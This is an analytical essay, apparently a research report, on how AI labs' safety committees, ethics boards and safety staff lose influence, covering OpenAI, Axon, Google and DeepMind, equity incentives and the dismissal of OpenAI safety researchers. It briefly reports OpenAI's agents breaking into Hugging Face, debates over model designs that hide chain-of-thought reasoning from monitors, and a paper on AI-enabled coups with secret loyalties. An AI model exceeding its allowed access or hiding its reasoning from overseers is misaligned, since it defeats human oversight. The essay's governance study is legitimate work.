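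A company can also weaken a committee by leaving rules unchanged. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet specified safeguards for models at the Critical level, and wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI had promised an update. At the end of September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. No newer version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be public.

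Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of improvising Astra's safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it paused some training, kept many Astra workloads on hold until they met a higher security standard, and published the protections it was adding, all of which took time and money. That reply is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but it doesn't help the SAG much. Without a written standard that they can show a model fails, reviewers have to negotiate both the standard and the verdict shortly before a launch.

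### No staff of its own

A board committee needs people who can read the logs, rerun an analysis and notice what a presentation leaves out. The SSC consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone specifically to help oversee the company. The restructuring agreements require the company to supply the nonprofit with personnel and resources at no cost, but the contract isn't public, so such staff could exist without having been announced.

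Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer doesn't necessarily mean that the nonprofit has no oversight role. But a committee without analysts has to take most technical claims on trust, and in this case those claims would come from the company.

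The SAG works much closer to the evidence, but it too reviews reports that other employees write. Under the 2023 arrangements, these came from the preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The SAG may ask independent experts for their opinion on the evidence. This could make up for a shortage of staff, provided the group asks early enough and OpenAI's leadership, which controls the framework's resources, pays for the work.

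### What ethics staff told researchers

Academics had heard about several of these problems years before the current frameworks existed. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that colleagues largely assumed that talented engineers could judge ethical questions themselves, that technical fixes would solve social problems, and that the market set the limits of what a company could do. To be heard, ethics owners had to argue in those terms, which made it hard to make the case that a company shouldn't build something.

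Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described employers who acted mainly when customers, regulators or the press pressured them. This suggests that an internal reviewer's leverage often depends on pressure from outside the organisation.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Sanna Ali and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with about two dozen people who worked on AI ethics. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and they couldn't easily express ethical harm in the metrics that determined their colleagues' success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, so someone might spend a year earning a product team's trust and then have to start again with a new team. Workers who objected took a personal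 risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

All three studies relied heavily on the accounts of people doing ethics work, who may overestimate how often they were right. Most of the interviewees worked on issues like fairness and privacy in ordinary products, and none of the studies measured whether a person's influence fell from one decision to the next. The studies show that these obstacles were common in the industry, but not how much influence a frontier lab's safety group has lost.

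### Delegation, or a safety group that was wrong

Some apparent sidelining is ordinary delegation. Microsoft's staff carry out thousands of product reviews a year, and a senior committee that read them all would have no time for the dangerous ones. OpenAI normally requires no extra safeguards for a smaller model derived from one that fell below the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a large jump in capability. A committee could reasonably agree not to review such models.

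Safety reviewers can also be mistaken, and overruling them is then the right decision. Bing is a mixed case. Users' complaints in India foreshadowed the trouble in February 2023, after which Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, which suggests the warnings had some merit. But the harm was mostly embarrassment, and a small trial is a normal way to find out how a product behaves. Microsoft's decision to launch widely despite the complaints from the trial is harder to defend.

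A few kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- **Who gave the decision away.** If a committee has delegated something, it agreed beforehand which cases it wouldn't see, it gets a list of them later, and it can take the decision back. If managers have sidelined it, members tend to find out afterwards from somebody else.
- **What the testers knew.** An auditor could compare the committee's briefing with the testers' own notes, and check when each was written. A launch date that never moves, whatever the tests find, is a bad sign.
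- **When management overrules people.** If it rejects advice about equally often whether delay is cheap or expensive, the disagreements are probably about risk. If it does so only when a delay would be expensive, the money is probably deciding.
- **Whether the reviewers were right.** Members could write down before each release what they expect to go wrong and how likely it is.

Scoring those predictions works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a group warns that each of ten releases carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the company goes ahead with all ten. If the group is exactly right, there is still a 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, chance that nothing happens, so ten releases without a catastrophe are little evidence that the warnings were wrong. Scoring smaller claims, such as whether outsiders will break a particular safeguard within a month, would be more useful.

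Almost none of this evidence is public. OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendations, with some limits for sensitive material. Some of those records may come out in court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. To test that allegation, the state would probably have to ask what OpenAI's safety reviewers advised and what the company did next.

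## What happens when members resign or the body is dissolved?

When a company keeps bypassing a safety body, members can resign, or the company can close the body. The cases are easiest to compare by what the company had promised, what caused the break, what the company did next, and whether it changed the disputed decision. Companies seldom changed the decision. The clearest exception is Axon, which sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces and isn't an AI lab.

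### Axon's Taser drone

Axon's AI Ethics Board could only advise, but the company had promised to consult it, and for about four years the arrangement seemed to work. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

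The board spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot program, in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible program would need.

On 2 June 2022, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would place Taser drones in schools and other public places, with AI surveillance to activate them. The board had never considered this use, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Its chair, Barry Friedman, said he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board. On 6 June, nine of the board's 12 members resigned (Police Magazine puts the board's size at 13).

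Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said he had meant to "initiate a conversation", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He was also under pressure from EFF, a digital rights group, which had urged people to ask him tough questions in a public Reddit session. It is unclear how much the resignations and EFF's campaign each contributed to the pause.

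The pause was temporary. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer of drones and ground robots. That September it told The Markup that the Taser drone was still in research and development, with nothing for sale. This doesn't prove that the resignations delayed a product, because Smith's original delivery date had been a few years away. The resignations may have changed the drone's purpose, though. Axon now said interest was highest in public safety, and it didn't directly answer a question about demand from schools. But a drone for police to use instead of a gun is close to what the board had originally voted against.

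By then one of Axon's executive vice presidents was leading a new council to advise on "a limited number of products per year", and the old board's reports had apparently disappeared from the company's website. Axon has since expanded much further into drones. Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* describes a $1.2 billion investment, announced in November 2026, that makes Axon the only seller of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. It is unclear whether Axon still intends to arm a drone with a Taser.

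### Google's outside panels

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, said that to his knowledge Google's offer wasn't the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* 9to5Google, citing a profile in The Economist's *1843* magazine, reported that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, and that an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created.

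Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board or what it discussed, so outsiders couldn't check any of this. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in 2016 that the board had convened and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, saying it was more important for a body meant for long-term issues to do its work well than to do it quickly.

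DeepMind's founders later sought more independence, and one idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review DeepMind's research, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). It isn't clear whether this board replaced the earlier one or whether the 2014 agreement still applies. This history looks a lot like the hold-up problem, since the founders could no longer choose another buyer after the sale and had to negotiate with Google.

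DeepMind also created a panel of independent reviewers for its work with British hospitals. The panel, which included Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, first met in June 2016 and published annual reports. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman promised that the reviewers would be free to speak publicly and would have no contract or pay, so they had no income to lose by criticising DeepMind. In November 2018 Google announced that it was taking over the team behind DeepMind's hospital app. Critics said this breached DeepMind's assurances about keeping patient data apart from Google, while DeepMind said that hospitals would still control the data. DeepMind also said that the panel, designed for a British company, was unlikely to suit a global effort, and the panel came to an end. The reviewers had been free to criticise DeepMind but had no control over the reorganisation.

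Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. Google announced its eight outside members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 of them signed a petition for her removal, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google told Vox that the council couldn't work as intended and cancelled it. The council never had a chance to dispute a product. Google's employees evidently had more leverage than its advisers, although Google closed the whole council when they had asked it to remove one person.

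### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru helped lead a team at Google that studied the harms of AI. The team could publish criticism but had no formal say over products. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) reports that in late November 2020 a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set out conditions for complying and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

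Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers protested, and chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised that her departure had led some employees to question their place at the company. Google promised to change how it reviewed research and handled departures. In February 2021 it fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it. Google still objected but couldn't stop publication, because some co-authors worked elsewhere. Gebru's conditional offer to leave also shows how a resignation threat can fail. It gives a reviewer leverage only if the company would rather keep her. Otherwise, the company can accept at once and choose the date she leaves.

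### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Because the share applied only to what OpenAI had in 2023, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total if the company's computing power grew tenfold.

The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that month and moved its work to other groups. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Later that month OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests the departures may have had some influence, but nothing public shows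 that OpenAI then provided the missing computing power.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI absorbed his AGI Readiness team into other departments. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Brundage had also been one of the nine who resigned from Axon's board four days after the company announced a flying Taser for schools. His concerns at OpenAI were more general, and there was no single product for the company to pause. The comparison is imperfect because he didn't present his resignation from OpenAI as an attempt to stop anything.

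OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and called this a routine reorganisation. The small team was meant to help keep the company's work consistent with its stated mission of benefiting humanity. No public dispute over a particular decision preceded the reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. By August he had left, along with the ethics chief and a safety leader, according to a Financial Times report cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

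The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 is partly about the meaning of "disbanded". The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work. OpenAI, which denies disbanding the team, said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin treats the division of the work as undisputed and adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February, stayed to work on the risks of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

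In April 2025 OpenAI had already told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work and that it had put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. By then the preparedness team had lost two leaders. OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job the following spring to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. Spreading specialists across a company can bring them closer to the models, which is a fair reason to do it, but Constantin objects that no single team now sees the whole picture. Changing leaders so often is harder to defend, since each new one has to learn whom to trust and which promises still stand.

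| Body | What the company promised | What caused the break | What the company did next | Did the disputed decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board (2014) | A neutral board, reportedly with control of any AGI | No public break; talks on independence failed in 2021 | Announced a board mostly of Google executives | No known dispute reached the board |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers (2016–2018) | Independence and freedom to speak | Google took over the hospital app | Let the panel end | No; the takeover went ahead |
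| Google's external council (2019) | Four meetings a year, advice only | Employees opposed one member | Cancelled the council | Google dropped the appointment, and the council with it |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board (2022) | Consultation, advice only | Smith announced the drone without consulting it | Paused the drone; created a new council | Yes, at first; development later continued |
| Google's Ethical AI team (2020–2021) | Research on AI's harms | Order to withdraw a paper | Removed both leaders; promised process changes | No; the paper appeared anyway |
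| OpenAI's Superalignment team (2023–2024) | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | Both leaders left | Moved the work to other groups | No public sign of it |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team (2024) | Advice on readiness | Brundage resigned | Absorbed the team | No single decision in dispute |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team (2026) | Work on the company's mission | Reorganisation | Reassigned the staff | No known dispute |
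| OpenAI's Preparedness team (2026) | Assessment of catastrophic risks | Reorganisation | Divided the work; denies disbanding the team | No known dispute |

These cases can't show how often threats to resign succeed. A threat that works in private leaves no public trace, so the known cases probably make the tactic look weaker than it is.

### What a resignation can achieve

Members can resign only once, so the nine who had already left could not resign again in protest when Axon bought Sky-Hero. In January 2023 former members said in a report that a person should make every decision to use force and that local lawmakers should approve the drones first, but Axon was free to ignore the report. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, also asked investors to vote to end the project, and complained that Smith still hadn't committed to heeding the new council.

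Members who resign also lose their access. The Axon members wrote that the board had given them "an unparalleled view" of what police technology makers were thinking of producing, and that they had used it to inform the public and legislators. After resigning, they had to follow the project from outside. Axon wouldn't make members of the new council available for interviews, so outsiders lost a source too.

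Whether anyone notices a departure depends partly on the issue behind it. Most people can picture a drone with a Taser in a classroom, but a missing share of computing power is much harder to get angry about. Secrecy also matters. If someone had resigned from DeepMind's ethics board in 2015, the public wouldn't have known she was on it. The public learned of Candela's change of job from his LinkedIn post about three weeks later. A departing employee who has signed a non-disparagement agreement may not be able to explain why she left.

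Axon had a replacement council within about four months, which suggests that nine well-known members who resigned together weren't very hard to replace, at least if the company would accept a less independent body. Losing a leading researcher can hurt a lab more, particularly if a competitor hires her. Leike went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, followed in August 2024. Their knowledge helped a rival, and they could continue their safety research there. But OpenAI then had fewer senior people who might object to the next release.

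The number of people threatening to resign matters more than how well known they are. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave over the dismissal of Sam Altman, and the company could hardly have replaced them all. A small safety team can't make a threat on that scale unless other engineers join it.

The Axon board probably should have made its threat to resign explicit beforehand. Friedman pleaded with Smith before the announcement without success, and Smith gave way only after the resignations. He may not have expected so many members to leave. If the board had told him in writing that most of them would resign over any public announcement made without consulting them, he might have waited, and they would still have had their seats.

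### When AI does more of the work

An employee's threat to leave is weaker if the company can do her work without her. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a much more dramatic version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. People who want to take power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could replace those people, and its developers could make it loyal to one leader. The paper also considers how the heads of AI projects might build secret loyalties into their systems or keep the strongest ones for themselves.

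A release decision is much less extreme than a coup, but in both cases AI could reduce the leverage of people who refuse to cooperate. A lab would need less capable AI than a coup leader, who would have to replace almost everyone who might refuse. To overrule its safety staff, the lab only has to be able to manage without the ones who object.

Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose that a fraction s of a lab's researchers walk out, and that people do a fraction h of its research while AI does the rest. If AI can carry on without the people who left, the lab loses

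s × h

of its output. With 30% of researchers gone and people doing everything, it loses 30%. If AI does 26% of the work, it loses about 22%, and if AI does 80%, only 6%. But suppose that a person has to choose and check every experiment, and that the remaining staff are already fully occupied. The lab then still loses about 30%, however much of the work AI does in between.

How much a walkout would hurt a lab depends on whether people are still the bottleneck, and the labs' figures for 2026 don't quite settle that. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting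 four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A walkout would probably still hurt for now, but employees may not have that leverage for long if Claude's share of the work at Anthropic keeps rising at close to the pace it did between February and August.

Automation threatens the leverage of some objectors more than others. A professor on an outside panel gets hers from her reputation, not from doing the lab's research. Staff reviewers have more to lose, because much of their leverage comes from their daily work, and AI may learn to run their tests. They would still have their inside knowledge. If fewer people understand how a lab built a model, each is a more important witness, but it's also easier for the lab to keep them all happy.

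Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend enforceable rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the strongest systems. These checks would be in place before the lab can operate without employees who might refuse to cooperate.

The July 2026 employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* is some evidence against the pessimistic view of staff leverage. It came out while Anthropic's automation figure was rising steeply, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Staff got a public commitment of sorts without anyone having to resign, which is more than Leike or Gebru got by leaving.

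An endorsement requires little of a company, however, until it holds back a model it would otherwise have released. OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but a more obvious reason is that its agents had just broken into Hugging Face. The leaders of both companies may also have agreed with the letter already, in which case the letter is weak evidence of what employees could win against the leaders' wishes.

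Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind came closer to testing that. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to agencies within the US Department of Homeland Security. He then tried to keep it from signing a military AI deal while the Pentagon was pressing companies to accept terms with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wanted the company's ethics commitments "to hold under pressure". In 2017 Tallinn had cited an arms race in autonomous weapons as an example of why DeepMind needed an ethics board. Turner left in 2026, and there is no public sign that the board Google promised in 2014 played any part in the dispute.

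## How do pay, equity and future jobs shape what members say?

A reviewer thinking of objecting to a release or resigning over it also has her own money and career to consider. These may influence her without her noticing, because "this isn't the right moment" is usually plausible.

### Looking good to future employers

Employers judge people partly by their record, so people act today with those later judgements in mind. Economists call this motive career concerns. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) models it with a manager who in each period produces

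output = talent + effort + luck

Nobody, including the manager himself, knows exactly how talented he is, and employers see only his total output. They pay him in advance, based on the talent they infer from his earlier output. Extra effort doesn't raise his pay this year, but it makes him look more talented, which raises his pay in later years.

Each new result counts for less as the record grows. If what employers know at the start is about as informative as one year's output, the first year's result gets half the weight in their revised estimate, the second year's a third and the tenth year's an eleventh. Newcomers therefore have the most to gain from extra effort to impress employers. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't mislead them, but a manager who made less effort than they expected would look less talented than he is. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial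 Incentive Problems”*, later fixed some errors in the mathematics and found that the results held qualitatively.

In the model, every employer wants more talent. A safety reviewer's record reveals her judgement but also how readily she would delay a launch, and a lab may not want a reviewer who is more willing to do that. If all reviewers tone down their objections a little, managers will learn to take mild objections seriously and will lose little information. But the first reviewer to write plainly will look like an alarmist.

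Thinking about future jobs could also encourage members to speak candidly, if future employers value candour and can recognise it. Holmström shows that reputation gives people better incentives when their output is a more accurate guide to their talent. Warnings about rare disasters are a very poor guide to a reviewer's talent, because the disaster usually doesn't happen and even a sound warning then looks like a false alarm. Her reasoning is probably also confidential, so another employer can't check it but can easily hear that she was difficult to work with.

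The simplest version of Holmström's model implies that people with long records should speak most freely, because they have little left to prove. James Thomson's account of the Vietnam years doesn't fit this well, since even wealthy officials with secure reputations kept quiet. Holmström's second version fits better. It assumes that talent changes over time, so people have to keep proving themselves, and a Washington reputation for being effective probably changed quickly.

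### Four things an objector can lose

A lab employee who objects may risk her unvested equity, her next job, her standing inside the company, and her access to its models and researchers.

Unvested equity is stock the company has promised an employee but will give her only if she stays long enough. She loses it if she resigns, and normally also if the company fires her, even if she was right about the model.

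A researcher's next job depends on a small number of employers, because few companies train the most capable models. If she publicly denounces one lab, the others may be wary of hiring her. Nonprofits and government institutes may think better of her for it, but they usually pay less.

A committee member's promotion and standing depend on her managers and colleagues. They can leave her out of a meeting or give an interesting project to someone else without threatening her. She may not be able to tell whether this has anything to do with an objection she raised, so pressure is hard to prove, and she may suspect it even when there is none.

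Access to unreleased models probably matters most to the people who care most about safety. A competitor can replace the shares a researcher gives up, but if she leaves the industry, she can't study those models anymore. Fear of losing access can draw her into what Thomson called the effectiveness trap, in which people keep quiet now to preserve their influence later.

### What leaving would cost

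Lost equity is the easiest of these losses to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher joins a lab and receives shares worth $2.4 million, which vest over four years, a quarter after 12 months and then $50,000 worth every month. The share price stays the same for now. In the last column, she may also keep her vested shares only if she promises never to criticise the company.

| She leaves after | Vested | Lost by leaving | Lost by leaving and refusing the promise |
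|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $0 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| 12 months | $0.6 million | $1.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 24 months | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 36 months | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| 48 months | $2.4 million | $0 | $2.4 million |

Under the ordinary terms, the longer a researcher stays, the less money she gives up by leaving. Waiting from month 11 to month 12 is worth $600,000, so a researcher who has decided to resign has a strong reason to stay a few more weeks, perhaps past the release that troubled her.

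In practice, what she would lose by leaving may not shrink. If the share price triples by month 24, her unvested half is worth $3.6 million, more than the whole grant was worth when she joined. The company may also give her new shares every year or two, each with its own four-year vesting schedule.

If she objects without resigning, her expected loss depends on how likely the company is to fire her for it. With $3.6 million unvested, a 5% chance of dismissal costs her $180,000 on average, and a 20% chance costs $720,000. Vague rules about what staff may say can therefore be expensive for her even if the company rarely fires anyone.

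If a competitor offered her $3 million in new shares, she would lose only $600,000 by moving there, compared with $3.6 million by leaving the industry. Equity therefore gives an unhappy researcher a reason to join a rival rather than leave the industry, and joining a rival does nothing to slow the industry down.

OpenAI once had terms like those in the table's last column. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees never to disparage the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who described the Bing test, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

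Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then reported that company documents bearing his signature contained such a provision. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the promise unless the agreement bound both sides. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could have silenced former employees, so we can't tell from Altman's reply how many kept quiet.

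### A resignation before vesting

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months. He told Axios that employees' equity only began to vest after six months, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said he was leaving the industry. So he probably didn't have a competitor's offer to make up for the shares he gave up. His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. The lost equity made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, although he could have been sincere and still wrong about the danger.

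Coxon's case shows that unvested equity doesn't silence everyone. It is little help in judging how often equity does silence people, because researchers who wait two months for their shares and then leave quietly don't make the news. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers at Google and elsewhere who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later, so Anthropic had no particular release to reconsider.

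Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This is evidence that lab employees can speak. But Anthropic's own leaders talk openly about catastrophic risk, so giving a general warning is probably much safer for an employee there than telling customers that next week's model isn't ready.

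### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees became public on 1 October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

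Balesni and Korbak had campaigned to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Some workers at AI companies were discussing new designs for models that would write out less of this reasoning. In August Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide it from people. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit.

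On 1 September The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into meetings at the same hour and fired them.

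OpenAI gave its position in a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, and in comments to Fortune and the Journal. The researchers gave theirs in a joint letter, in interviews and in posts that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes.

| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
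|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | A pattern of misconduct that broke clear policies on sensitive information | They never shared confidential information outside the company, and nobody explained in writing what they had mishandled |
| Signal | OpenAI hadn't approved its use, but this wasn't the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| Contact with outside groups | OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to communication with METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that this was the reason, and that talking to METR was his job |
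| An executive's email | Wang's access was not itself the problem | Wang says IT failed to remove access she no longer needed, and that she reported opening one sensitive email by mistake |
| Safety concerns | Not the cause; OpenAI doesn't fire people for raising them | Korbak believes that his warnings about monitoring were the cause |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also ask for clear rules on how employees may work with those groups, because the company had been developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

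OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly that they agreed about monitoring and were finalising contracts with outside assessors. They also said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They didn't describe the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them, and requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter also cites a New York Times report about two employees who had told executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI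 does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter, and there appears to be no independent finding on the dismissals.

An independent investigator could compare the messages with the policies in force that summer and check how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work. Without such an investigation, there is no good basis for choosing between the two accounts. Any lab has to stop employees from leaking model designs, and it can dismiss someone over sensitive information involved in a safety dispute without the dispute being the reason. But an accusation of mishandling information would also be a convenient pretext, because the company can cite confidentiality when anyone asks for details. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint after OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with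 three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The remaining staff have to guess too, because they know that their three colleagues were outspoken, but most of them presumably don't know what the investigation found. Korbak had once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes that post and argues that OpenAI can restore confidence only by making some sacrifice to show that dissent is safe. If the dismissals led an employee to raise her estimate of the risk of being dismissed for objecting from 5% to 20%, her expected loss from objecting would quadruple, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they're afraid to raise concerns, but he is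 not a neutral witness, and nobody seems to have published a survey.

Employees can reduce the risk by acting together. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. A future employer learns very little about someone from one signature among 394, and OpenAI could hardly dismiss everyone who signed. But it is much harder to find 394 people who know enough about a particular biology test to object to it.

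Labs also need to protect their reputations as employers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs fear their own staff deciding that they are "the bad guys", because this would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. He is advocating more public pressure on labs and doesn't measure its effects, but the argument is plausible. If he is right, firing a respected researcher hurts the lab, at least while good researchers are scarce.

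### Evidence from analysts and lawyers

Nobody appears to have measured how job prospects affect safety reviewers at AI labs. Economists have studied other people who judge companies and later work for them, a pattern often called the revolving door, and have found effects in both directions.

Credit analysts rate how likely a borrower is to repay, and some later join a firm they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies. Suppose an analyst raises a firm's rating by two notches before joining it, while a benchmark agency raises its own rating by one. The extra notch is a sign of favouritism, since a real improvement in the firm should have moved both ratings equally. The study found that departing analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not of the other firms they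 covered. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the firms' credit quality.

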